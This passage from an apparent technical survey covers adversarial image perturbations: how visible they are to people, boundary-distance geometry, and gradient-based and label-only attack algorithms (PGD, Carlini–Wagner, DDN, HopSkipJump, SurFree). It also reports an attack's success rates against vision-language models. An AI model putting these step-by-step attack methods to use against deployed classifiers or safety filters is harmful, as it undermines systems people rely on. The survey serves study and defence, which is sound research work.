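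These perturbations are far larger than is usual for boundary inputs. An L2 norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture is an RMS change of almost 28 grey levels. Participants who named the object correctly could presumably still see that something was wrong with the picture, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that whether people notice a change needs a separate test. They also accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their result shows that keeping the norm within the limits then in common use doesn't guarantee an unchanged meaning, though it doesn't show that every norm limit fails.

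Other experiments compared measures with people's judgements of similarity. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty students and researchers picked the five images closest to an original from up to twenty altered versions. They largely agreed with one another but not with the ranking by L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza and colleagues collected viewers' fidelity scores for adversarial images and used them to assess fifteen measures that might replace the norms.

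A stricter test uses the just-noticeable difference. If a measure matched human vision, it would give the same score to all the changes that people can only just notice in a picture. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network features all failed this test. The 3-norm came closest, but its scores still varied considerably. It is the cube root of the summed cubes of the absolute pixel changes, so it gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does.

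### The budget at which people notice

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people noticed adversarial noise of between 1 and 8 grey levels. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but caught those of around 4 to 8 grey levels at a "semi-consistent rate". Researchers usually test defences at 8 grey levels. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that smaller perturbations deserve more attention, because people are unlikely to catch the model's mistakes on them.

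*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a user study in which viewers spotted 27.4 per cent of altered images at a budget of 8 grey levels and 42 per cent at 16. The wide differences between attacks at 16 grey levels may come partly from how fully each one uses its budget, since the reported L2 figures imply an RMS change of about 9 grey levels for one attack and nearly 16 for another. The researchers were evaluating their own attack, so independent replication would be valuable.

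In the same work, the new attack succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as the perturbation became harder to see. Its success rate was 68 per cent at 16 grey levels, 44 per cent at 8 and 13 per cent at 4. The drop depends heavily on the target, since against Grok 4.7 the attack still succeeded in 98 per cent of cases at 8 grey levels.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* gives a more permissive limit. Six election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote the strongest noise that counted as "imperceivable". They accepted 16 grey levels under the L∞ norm and a length of 2 under the L2 norm. That is twice the perturbation size at which viewers in the user study spotted more than a quarter of the images. The kind of picture may explain the difference, but a vote by six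 people on an experimental setting is also much weaker evidence than a detection test.

The share of altered images that people flag should be compared with the share of unaltered images that the same people flag. Viewers who flag 27 per cent of altered images and 25 per cent of originals can barely tell them apart. If they flagged only 2 per cent of originals, they would clearly be seeing some difference. Picture quality, screen and instructions all affect how readily people flag an image. No single perturbation limit therefore marks the threshold of visibility, but the evidence supports a claim of invisibility much better at 1 or 2 grey levels than at 8 or 16.

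### Proving that a change is invisible

A study may find no significant difference between altered and original images simply because it had too few observers. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is small. Participants rate each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference in average rating of more than 0.2, in either direction, between real and altered images.

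The study covers unrestricted attacks, which set no limit on how much pixels can change and instead recolour or redraw parts of a picture in ways meant to look natural. The 346 participants worked online, on their own desktop screens, after passing tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, which were not shown in pairs, plus six further items used to check attention. The group was young, with a median age of 29, and screen resolution varied.

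All six attacks failed the imperceptibility test, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points between real and altered images, far outside the margin of 0.2. Untouched photographs averaged only 0.6 to 1.0, so participants were often unsure about those too. They doubted real photographs most in the study of AdvPP, the subtlest attack, where those photographs received their lowest average.

The less visible attacks also tended to be less effective. AdvPP fooled the model on 8.1 per cent of images, while Natural Color Fool, the most conspicuous attack, fooled it on 92.2 per cent. A seventh attack, which the researchers added later, had the smallest visible gap, at 1.0, and succeeded on 3.6 per cent. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and visible gap is about 0.8, which suggests that the two are related, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success and imperceptibility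 are not correlated. Seven attacks are a small sample, but the result fits the usual expectation that less visible attacks succeed less often.

The attacks probably looked worse because the researchers targeted a network trained to resist small perturbations, which forces an attacker to make larger changes. One of the six attacks, cAdv, which recolours parts of an image, did much better in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019). Users preferred its images to the originals 47.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if they could see no difference, and 43.7 per cent of the time when the changes were larger. For ordinary adversarial noise, the preference fell from 49.7 to 33.2 per cent as the average L∞ norm rose to 88 grey levels. In the later study, cAdv averaged −1.67, close to "definitely modified". The two studies also asked different questions,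 and asking people which of two pictures they prefer does not prompt them to look for signs of tampering.

Fazlija and colleagues also correlated the ratings with fifteen automatic measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, separately for each attack. The strongest rank correlation was 0.46, for a newer learned measure called TOPIQ on the simplest recolouring attack. SSIM's correlation on the same images was 0.07. For each of the other five attacks, the strongest correlation for any measure was only between 0.10 and 0.27.

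Noisy ratings only partly explain the low correlations. Participants gave about 17,300 ratings to some 5,600 altered images, or roughly three per image, and no measure can correlate closely with an average of three opinions. But the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation for them was still only 0.10.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated the same images at a small fraction of the cost of human viewers, but it was a workable substitute only for obvious alterations. It recognised 95 per cent of the Natural Color Fool images as modified but only 29 per cent of the AdvPP ones. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. A model can therefore screen out crude alterations, but it is least reliable for subtle ones, which still require a human study.

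### Unnoticed but not without effect

People can fail to notice a perturbation and still respond to it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues flashed pictures for less than a tenth of a second, covered them with a masking pattern, and asked observers to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations, computed against a group of neural networks, could change a pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, and they shifted observers' answers towards the class the networks had been steered to. This happened even when neither option was correct, so the perturbation did more than make the right answer harder to see. The perturbation turned upside down did not have the same effect, which is evidence against general loss of image quality as the cause.

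That budget is large, and Sharif and colleagues object that it exceeds the norms common in practice. The short exposure also matters, because people who had time to look identified the objects correctly. At 32 grey levels, a perturbation can also contain faint, real features of the other class, such as a hint of fur or an outline. In that case the observers were responding sensibly to weak evidence, and we can learn little from the experiment about perturbations that nobody can see.

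Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, addressed both exposure time and perturbation size. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, such as a vase that a network classified as a cat in one version and as a truck in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, and participants typically felt they were guessing. Over many trials, they still picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

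The bias was small and appeared only when averaged over many choices. Nobody mistook the vase for a cat, but a forced choice between two pictures can reveal a sensitivity that would never affect how someone describes either one. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect more to statistical regularities of natural images, which people and networks both pick up, than to the networks' design. If they are right, a perturbation computed for a network carries some information for a human viewer, even when it is too small for the viewer to report seeing it.

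## Distance to the decision boundary and the cost of gradient search

A tighter limit on perturbation size makes the change harder to see, but it also confines the search to a smaller region around the host image. No search can succeed if that region doesn't reach the decision boundary. Otherwise, the computation needed depends on what guides the search. A search guided by gradients needs little computation until the limit shrinks almost to the distance between the host image and the boundary.

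### The shortest perturbation that can work

A linear classifier is the simplest case, because a formula gives the exact answer. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where this sum is zero. A perturbation δ changes the sum by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary from the host image x only if |w·δ| = |w·x + b|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| never exceeds ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. Every perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has at least the length

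d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is unique and runs parallel to w, perpendicular to the boundary. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class in turn, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) show in *Robustness of classifiers*. The gap between the two classes' scores replaces w·x + b, the difference between their weight vectors replaces w, and d is the smallest of the resulting distances. For the L∞ norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the shortest perturbation is a step of the fast gradient sign method.

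A perturbation must have a norm of at least d to reach the boundary, so its PSNR can't exceed 20 log₁₀(√n / d). For a 32×32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, at a distance of 0.23 from the boundary, the maximum PSNR is 47.6 dB. Someone who knows w and b can find a solution at 30 dB or at 47 dB with the same single calculation, but no solution exists at 48 dB.

A failed search can mean that no solution exists within the limit, or that one exists and the search missed it. More computing time helps only in the second case. For a linear classifier, the formula for the distance to the decision boundary shows which case applies, but for a deep network there is usually no way to tell from a failed search.

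### Blind noise and a guided step

Someone who knows nothing about the model could add random noise and check whether the label changes. Let the noise be Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every pixel value. Only its component along w moves the image towards the boundary, and that component also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The probability that one noisy copy crosses is

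P = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The RMS change is σ, so halving σ raises the PSNR by 6 dB. The table applies the formula to the image at distance 0.23, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Perturbation | PSNR (dB) | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with σ = d | 12.8 | 1 in 6 |
| Noise with σ = d/3 | 22.3 | 1 in 740 |
| Noise with σ = d/6 | 28.3 | 1 in a billion |
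| Noise with σ = d/12 | 34.4 | 1 in 6 × 10³² |
| Step along the gradient | 47.6 | certain |

Tightening the limit by 6 dB, from the second row to the third, raises the expected number of tries from about 740 to about a billion. A computer that checks 10,000 images a second needs less than a tenth of a second for 740 tries and about 28 hours for a billion. A further 6 dB makes blind search infeasible, although the limit is still 13 dB below the ceiling. Label-only attacks do much better because they use each answer to choose the next query.

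The gradient step has an advantage of 10 log₁₀ n decibels over noise with σ = d, which is 35 dB for a 32×32 colour image and 52 dB for a 224×224 one. Noise changes the image in n independent directions, so its typical length is σ√n, but only one of those directions matters. The gradient step puts its whole length into that direction.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the distance to the boundary from an error rate measured in noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a linear model that mislabels 1 per cent of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.1. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, but the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A model can therefore seem fairly resistant to heavy noise and still have an error more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy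 is.

### Curved boundaries

The boundary of a deep network bends, and in principle it could curve towards the host image in a few directions that noise almost never hits. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A small ball means a sharp bend. They prove that a boundary that is flat enough behaves almost like a plane, even for a search confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning combinations of m randomly chosen patterns. In the linear case the shortest successful perturbation in such a subspace has a length of about

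√(n/m) · d

and their theorem gives the same scaling, within constant factors, for gently curved boundaries. A search confined to 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long, at a cost of 20 dB.

They tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces from the full space down to a hundredth of the dimensions, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. Both lengths came from a search algorithm, so the ratio is between the distances it found, not the true minima. The theorem also requires a very flat boundary. The ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary at a hundredth of the dimensions, and at least 750,000 times that distance for a single random direction in a 224×224 colour image. They found the curvature too difficult to estimate numerically in so many dimensions,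 so they drew two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in the slices were nearly straight, except where the regions of three classes met.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) shows that the √n gap between random noise and the shortest perturbation also holds when the boundary is only approximately flat near the image. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that the boundary around a single image can still look strongly curved, flat or far away, depending on the directions of the slice. It is far away in most random slices, which is consistent with the low success of random noise. A nearly flat boundary is compatible with the earlier finding that networks are not linear along adversarial directions, because the scores can change nonlinearly while the surface where they tie stays flat.

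Ford and colleagues compared the linear prediction with real networks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured how much noise produced a 1 per cent error rate, then used a gradient search to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images to make it more resistant) departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise implied.

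An individual picture can deviate much more from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. A search free to choose any class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The noise test did not reveal this error, so a low error rate in noise does not guarantee that the nearest error is far away.

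If any classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary meets this bound exactly, so at a given error rate, curving the boundary cannot keep noisy images farther from errors. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not the clean photograph, but it shows that even a few errors in noise put most noisy images close to an error.

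### Search algorithms for deep networks

In a linear classifier, w gives the direction to the decision boundary from every point, but in a deep network that direction changes from point to point, so one step is rarely enough. The usual algorithms repeatedly compute a gradient and move, differing mainly in how they control the length of the perturbation. One forward pass gives the network's scores, and one backward pass gives a gradient.

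Projected gradient descent works within a fixed budget ε. It starts at the host image, or at a random point near it, and then repeats

δ ← Proj_ε(δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

where g is the gradient of the cost and α is the length of a step. The projection Proj_ε shrinks δ to length ε if it has become longer, and leaves it alone otherwise. Under the L∞ norm, the algorithm steps by the signs of the gradient and cuts every change back to between −ε and ε. It also clips the image to the valid pixel range. The aim is the highest possible cost within the budget, so the result is often longer than it needs to be.

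Shirian and colleagues compared attacks that used projection to keep each pixel change within a cap at every step with attacks that ran uncapped and had their results clipped afterwards. Projecting during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the success rate. Clipping a finished perturbation removes some of its effect, while a search kept within the cap can shift that effect to other pixels.

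DeepFool searches directly for the boundary by treating the network as linear at the current point. For each rival class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the length of the gap's gradient, which gives the distance to the boundary for a linear classifier. It moves to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation until the label changes. This takes few rounds because the boundary is nearly flat, but DeepFool does not search for a closer crossing after the label changes.

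Carlini and Wagner's attack, often shortened to C&W, combines length and misclassification in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + C · max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ)

Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. When κ is zero, the second term disappears as soon as another class's logit exceeds Z_y. With a larger κ, the misclassification must be clearer, which requires a larger perturbation. The penalty weight C balances the two terms. If C is too low, the search stops before the boundary, and if it is too high, the perturbation tends to be larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly with different values of C, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success.

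A linear classifier shows why no single value of C suits every image. Minimising the sum reaches the boundary only when C is at least 2d / ‖w‖₂, where d is the distance to the boundary and ‖w‖₂ is the rate at which the gap between the logits closes along the shortest path. C must therefore be higher for images that are far from the boundary or whose logits change slowly. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) report that the best values of C on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values, which fits the formula if their boundaries are farther away.

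The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues introduced, removes the penalty weight. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and add a step along it to the perturbation. The length of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient.
2. If the current image already fools the model, multiply the permitted length ε by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the length ε.
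4. Clip the image to the valid pixel range.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model. With γ at 0.05, each success raises the PSNR by about 0.45 dB, so about 45 successes in a row shorten a perturbation tenfold. Near the closest point of the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair shortens the perturbation by 0.25 per cent (a factor of 1 − γ²). The strip between two processors' boundaries is much thinner than these last steps, so boundary inputs need a modified gradient step.

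On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes (roughly 0.6 seconds per image), while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours (roughly 126 seconds per image). DDN also achieved better results on these images when any wrong class counted as a success.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) applies a similar idea to other norms. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) starts from the host image with an infinite budget, which leaves its first exploration unconstrained (*HO-FMN*, 2024). It then alternates between adjusting the budget and moving the perturbation within it. FMN sets the budget from the linear distance formula until it finds a first error, then lowers the budget whenever the current image fools the model. It produced smaller perturbations than existing attacks under the L0, L1 and L∞ norms and was about level with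 the best ones under L2.

### Iterations and distance reached

Comparisons between attacks are often unfair, because researchers allow different amounts of computation and use different implementations. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. They adapted attacks with a fixed perturbation budget to search for the smallest perturbation by running each one ten times. They doubled the budget after each failure and halved it after each success until they had one budget that worked and one that did not, then used the remaining runs to bisect the interval between them. If those two budgets differ by a factor of two, six bisections narrow the gap to about 1.6 per cent, or 0.14 dB.

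Their score, called optimality, compares each attack with the shortest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let A be the area under the curve of the model's accuracy against the budget, A* the same area for these best results, ρ the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the budget at which the best results fool the model on every image. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

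An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100 per cent. The table gives scores under the L2 norm for two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Forward and backward passes, ordinary network | Optimality, ordinary network | Optimality, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 40 and 20 | 45.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepFool | 4 and 24 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 1,000 and 990 | 93.6% | 86.4% |
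| Carlini and Wagner | 780 and 780 | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| FMN | 1,000 and 1,000 | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| DDN | 1,000 and 1,000 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Adaptive projected gradient, several target classes | 579 and 536 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The single-step attack needs more than one pass because it also searches for the smallest perturbation budget that works. DeepFool needs more backward passes than forward ones because it computes a separate gradient for each rival class.

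Converting an optimality score into a ratio of perturbation lengths requires an assumption about the hardest image in the collection. If that image needs four times the average perturbation, a score of 67 per cent means perturbations about twice as long as the best known ones, a loss of 6 dB, and a score of 98 per cent means perturbations about 6 per cent longer, a loss of 0.5 dB. On that assumption, going from DeepFool's 28 passes to DDN's 2,000 gains about 5.5 dB, and better algorithms have little room to improve on the best results so far. The score cannot measure how far those results are from the true minimum, because nobody knows that minimum for these networks.

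Nearly all of the most successful attacks normalise or project the gradient so that the size of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient, which can vary by orders of magnitude during a search. All of the top-ranked attacks also vary their step size, and smaller steps towards the end help them settle close to the boundary.

The comparison also included a network defended by obscuring its gradients. DeepFool fooled this network on every image, but with an optimality of only 0.9 per cent, so its perturbations were nearly useless as estimates of the distance. Adaptive projected gradient descent reached an optimality of 95.8 per cent on it. So much shorter perturbations existed, and the defence had only made them harder for some algorithms to find.

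The choice of software implementation can have the same effect. On ImageNet, two implementations of adaptive projected gradient descent scored 95.9 and 36.2 per cent under the L2 norm. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two used different loss functions. The failure of a single attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe below a certain distortion.

### Success as the limit tightens

The success rate of an ideal attack at budget ε is the share of images whose distance to the boundary is at most ε, so it drops as ε shrinks. An attack that minimises the perturbation gives the whole curve of success rate against ε in one run, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run. The median perturbation is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images.

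The experiments of Shirian and colleagues give points on this curve at high PSNR. They limited the sum of absolute changes to B and each single change to c, so the square of the L2 norm cannot exceed B·c, and every perturbation has a PSNR of at least 10 log₁₀(n / (B·c)). B was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of one attack, a version of adaptive projected gradient descent for the L1 norm, on ordinarily trained networks. The PSNRs for ImageNet assume inputs of 224×224 pixels.

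| Network and images | Cap (grey levels) | Guaranteed PSNR | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 40.9 dB | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.9 dB | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 49.9 dB | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 | 56.8 dB | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 4 | 56.8 dB | 63.5% | 67.3% |

Against ordinary networks, a gradient search still succeeds on most images with PSNR limits between 40 and 57 dB. These are the tightest limits tested that kept at least 95 per cent of the unlimited search's success rate, so the steep drop in success comes at even tighter limits. The ImageNet networks in this table withstand more attacks than the CIFAR ones, but their PSNR limits are 7 to 16 dB higher, partly because a larger image has more pixels over which to spread the perturbation.

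In two rows, the success rate is higher with the cap than without it. The true risk cannot be higher, because every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed solutions that the capped search found. Differences of a few points between measured success rates can therefore reflect the search algorithm rather than the distance to the boundary.

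Adversarial training makes small perturbations less likely to fool a network. When Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on DDN perturbations, it still classified 67.6 per cent of images correctly under attacks with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, which corresponds to a PSNR of at least 40.9 dB. A network trained on projected-gradient perturbations classified 56.1 per cent correctly. The two networks' error rates, 32.4 and 43.9 per cent, include images they misclassified without any attack. At the same minimum PSNR, an attack fooled the ordinary ResNet-18 in the table on 92.7 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

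On handwritten digits, the DDN-trained network kept 87.2 per cent accuracy against attacks limited to an L2 norm of 1.5, and the other network kept 67.3 per cent. For a 28×28 image, that limit corresponds to a PSNR of only 25.4 dB. At the higher PSNRs where a change would be hard to see, an attack is limited to a much smaller norm.

Adversarial training makes the smallest adversarial perturbations larger more than it hinders the search for them. DDN's optimality was 96.6 per cent on the adversarially trained network, against 98.0 per cent on the ordinary one, so the gradients still led to nearly the best known perturbations, although these were longer. The simpler attacks lost more optimality. DeepFool fell from 67.2 to 50.0 per cent, which suggests that its linear estimate is less accurate on adversarially trained networks.

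### Visibility in the objective

A search can also minimise a perceptual measure instead of the L2 norm, which can make the perturbation less visible but its PSNR worse. Suppose that half of an image is texture, where the visibility threshold is four times as high as in the smooth half, and that a linear classifier weights all pixel values equally. The adversarial perturbation with the highest PSNR changes every pixel value by the same amount. If the search instead minimises the squared changes after dividing each change by the threshold for that pixel, the textured pixels change 16 times as much as the smooth ones. The PSNR falls by 2.5 dB, while the RMS change in units of the threshold falls by slightly more than half.

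SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference all have gradients, so a search can include them directly in its objective, but limits on them are harder to enforce than an L2 limit. To enforce an L2 limit, the search only has to rescale the perturbation. There is no comparably simple way to find the nearest image with, say, an SSIM of 0.95. Searches therefore either add the measure as a penalty, which again requires choosing a weight, or alternate between two goals.

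Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) propose two attacks in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. The first replaces the squared L2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's objective with the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000. The second, PerC-AL, alternates between stepping towards misclassification while the model is still right and reducing the colour difference while it is wrong.

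Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine existing attacks instead of designing a new one. In each of several stages, ten attacks perturb the current image, and DASH forms a weighted average of their results, with the unaltered input as an eleventh option. The next stage starts from that average. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

1.3 · p_y + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

where p_y is the model's confidence in the correct class. The training takes 100 passes over the data. Its cost is shared across many images, because weights trained on one model also worked well on others.

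The extra work did little to improve the images' appearance. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, DASH took 0.96 seconds per image and a carefully tuned Carlini and Wagner attack took 0.11. Both succeeded on every image, with an average SSIM of 0.944. DASH had a slightly better LPIPS, 0.0139 against 0.0153. On ImageNet, the Carlini and Wagner attack had the better SSIM, 0.978 against 0.965. Slower attacks based on image generators did no better. For example, DiffAttack took 12.4 seconds per image on the CIFAR-100 network, reached an SSIM of 0.912 and succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time.

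DASH's clear advantage was durability. After JPEG compression, it still succeeded on 99.9 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 87.7 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to their objective, which keeps lowering confidence in the correct class after the label has changed and so pushes the image farther past the boundary. Using three stages instead of one raised the success rate from 72.9 to 100 per cent but lowered similarity, measured by SSIM, from 0.985 to 0.944. The similarity scores come from automatic measures, which predict visibility poorly.

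### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Finding a short perturbation is much easier than proving that no shorter one exists. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear and the distance formula applies. But N units have up to 2^N such patterns, and the nearest error could lie in any of them.

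Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking whether a ReLU network has a property of this kind is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical puzzles into networks, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The Reluplex program nevertheless verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units by ruling out many patterns of active and inactive units at once. By comparison, an image classifier such as ResNet-50 applies ReLU to millions of values per picture.

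Even approximating the smallest perturbation is hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest L1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln N, where N is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about nine. The paper also gives fast methods for computing a lower bound, a distance within which no error can exist. On small networks for handwritten digits, these bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum, and the methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

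Neither result implies that gradient search is slow in practice. Both concern worst-case networks, while trained image classifiers tend to have nearly flat boundaries around natural images, where gradients are a good guide. An attacker also does not need the exact minimum, since any error within the limit will do and a single forward pass confirms it. If the limit is 40 dB and the nearest error lies at 50 dB, a search can succeed with a perturbation three times as large as the minimum.

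The defender has the harder task of showing that no error exists within the limit. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a certificate like Weng and colleagues' gives a lower bound. If the limit falls between the two bounds, nobody knows whether an error exists within it, and a longer search that finds nothing does not settle the question.

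## Searching when only the model's answers are visible

Many online services return only a label, so the gradient algorithms of the previous section cannot run against them. The label stays the same throughout the region around the host image, so small changes there don't show which direction to try next. They become informative at the decision boundary, where the label changes in some directions but not others. Label-only searches therefore start with a perturbation large enough to change the label, then shrink it.

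### Working back from a misclassified image

The searcher first needs any image that the model labels differently from the host image, however different it looks. Heavy noise on top of the host image will do, and so will a photograph of something else. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, then repeats four steps:

1. Bisect towards the host image. Query the midpoint between the misclassified image and the host image, and keep the half in which the label flips. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
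2. Add many small random perturbations to the image at the boundary and record the label of each result.
3. Average these perturbations, counting those that gave the host image's label as negative. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
4. Move the image in that direction, and return to the first step.

The move in step 4 takes the image farther into the misclassified region, but it also changes the line back to the host image, which then usually crosses the boundary at a closer point. If u_i are N random directions of length 1, δ is the small probing distance, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the host image's label, the estimate in step 3 is

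ĝ = (1/N) · Σ_i φ(x_t + δu_i) · u_i

The older Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses random steps instead of such an estimate. It takes a random step sideways and a small step towards the host image, and keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on datasets as large as ImageNet. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

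SurFree (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) also avoids estimating the gradient, but it makes better use of each random direction. It picks a direction perpendicular to the segment between the host image and the current boundary image. The direction and the segment define a plane, and SurFree searches this plane along the circle that has the segment as its diameter. If the boundary is straight in this plane, the circle crosses it at the point closest to the host image, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. One or two queries determine which way to go around the circle, and bisection along the arc then finds the crossing. An unlucky direction reduces the distance to the host image only slightly, but the distance never increases.

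The search is much easier when the model returns confidence scores. Two queries, one at an image and one slightly to the side, then give the slope in that direction. This works at any image, including the host image, whereas labels give only the sign of the slope, and only at the boundary.

### How distance falls with cost

Salmani and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs and recorded the median L2 distance reached at different total costs. The table shows SurFree against ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches). In the total cost, a query counts as 2 units if the model returns the host image's class and 1 unit otherwise. About half of the queries in these attacks return that class, so the average query counts as about 1.5 units. The PSNRs assume 224×224 colour inputs.

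| Total cost (units) | Approximate queries | Median L2 distance | PSNR | Cost multiple per 6 dB, at the rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 9.3 | 32.4 dB | – |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | 6.2 | 35.9 dB | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 3,300 | 3.9 | 40.0 dB | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.9 | 42.5 dB | 5.1 |
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 43.8 dB | 6.6 |

The conversion to queries holds up against a second run, in which the host image's class cost 5 units. There 2,000 units also buy about 670 queries, and the median was 9.9, close to the 9.3 in the first row. (The paper's summary table prints 2.5 for 15,000 units at this higher price, where the detailed results have 3.4. The entry seems to have slipped in from the lower price.)

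A straight line fitted to the logarithms of distance and search effort gives a distance proportional to effort^−0.49. Halving the distance, which raises the PSNR by 6 dB, therefore takes about 4.2 times as much effort. Over the whole range, 15 times the effort raised the PSNR by 11.4 dB.

The single fit is not a general law. The last column shows that each further 6 dB took more queries as the search went on. The final figure of 6.6 is uncertain, since rounding in the printed distances allows anything from about 4.5 to 12, but the upward trend is clear. Reaching 60 dB would take about 700,000 units at the fitted rate and about 2.4 million at the rate of the last row. If the nearest error lies farther away than 60 dB allows, no number of queries is enough.

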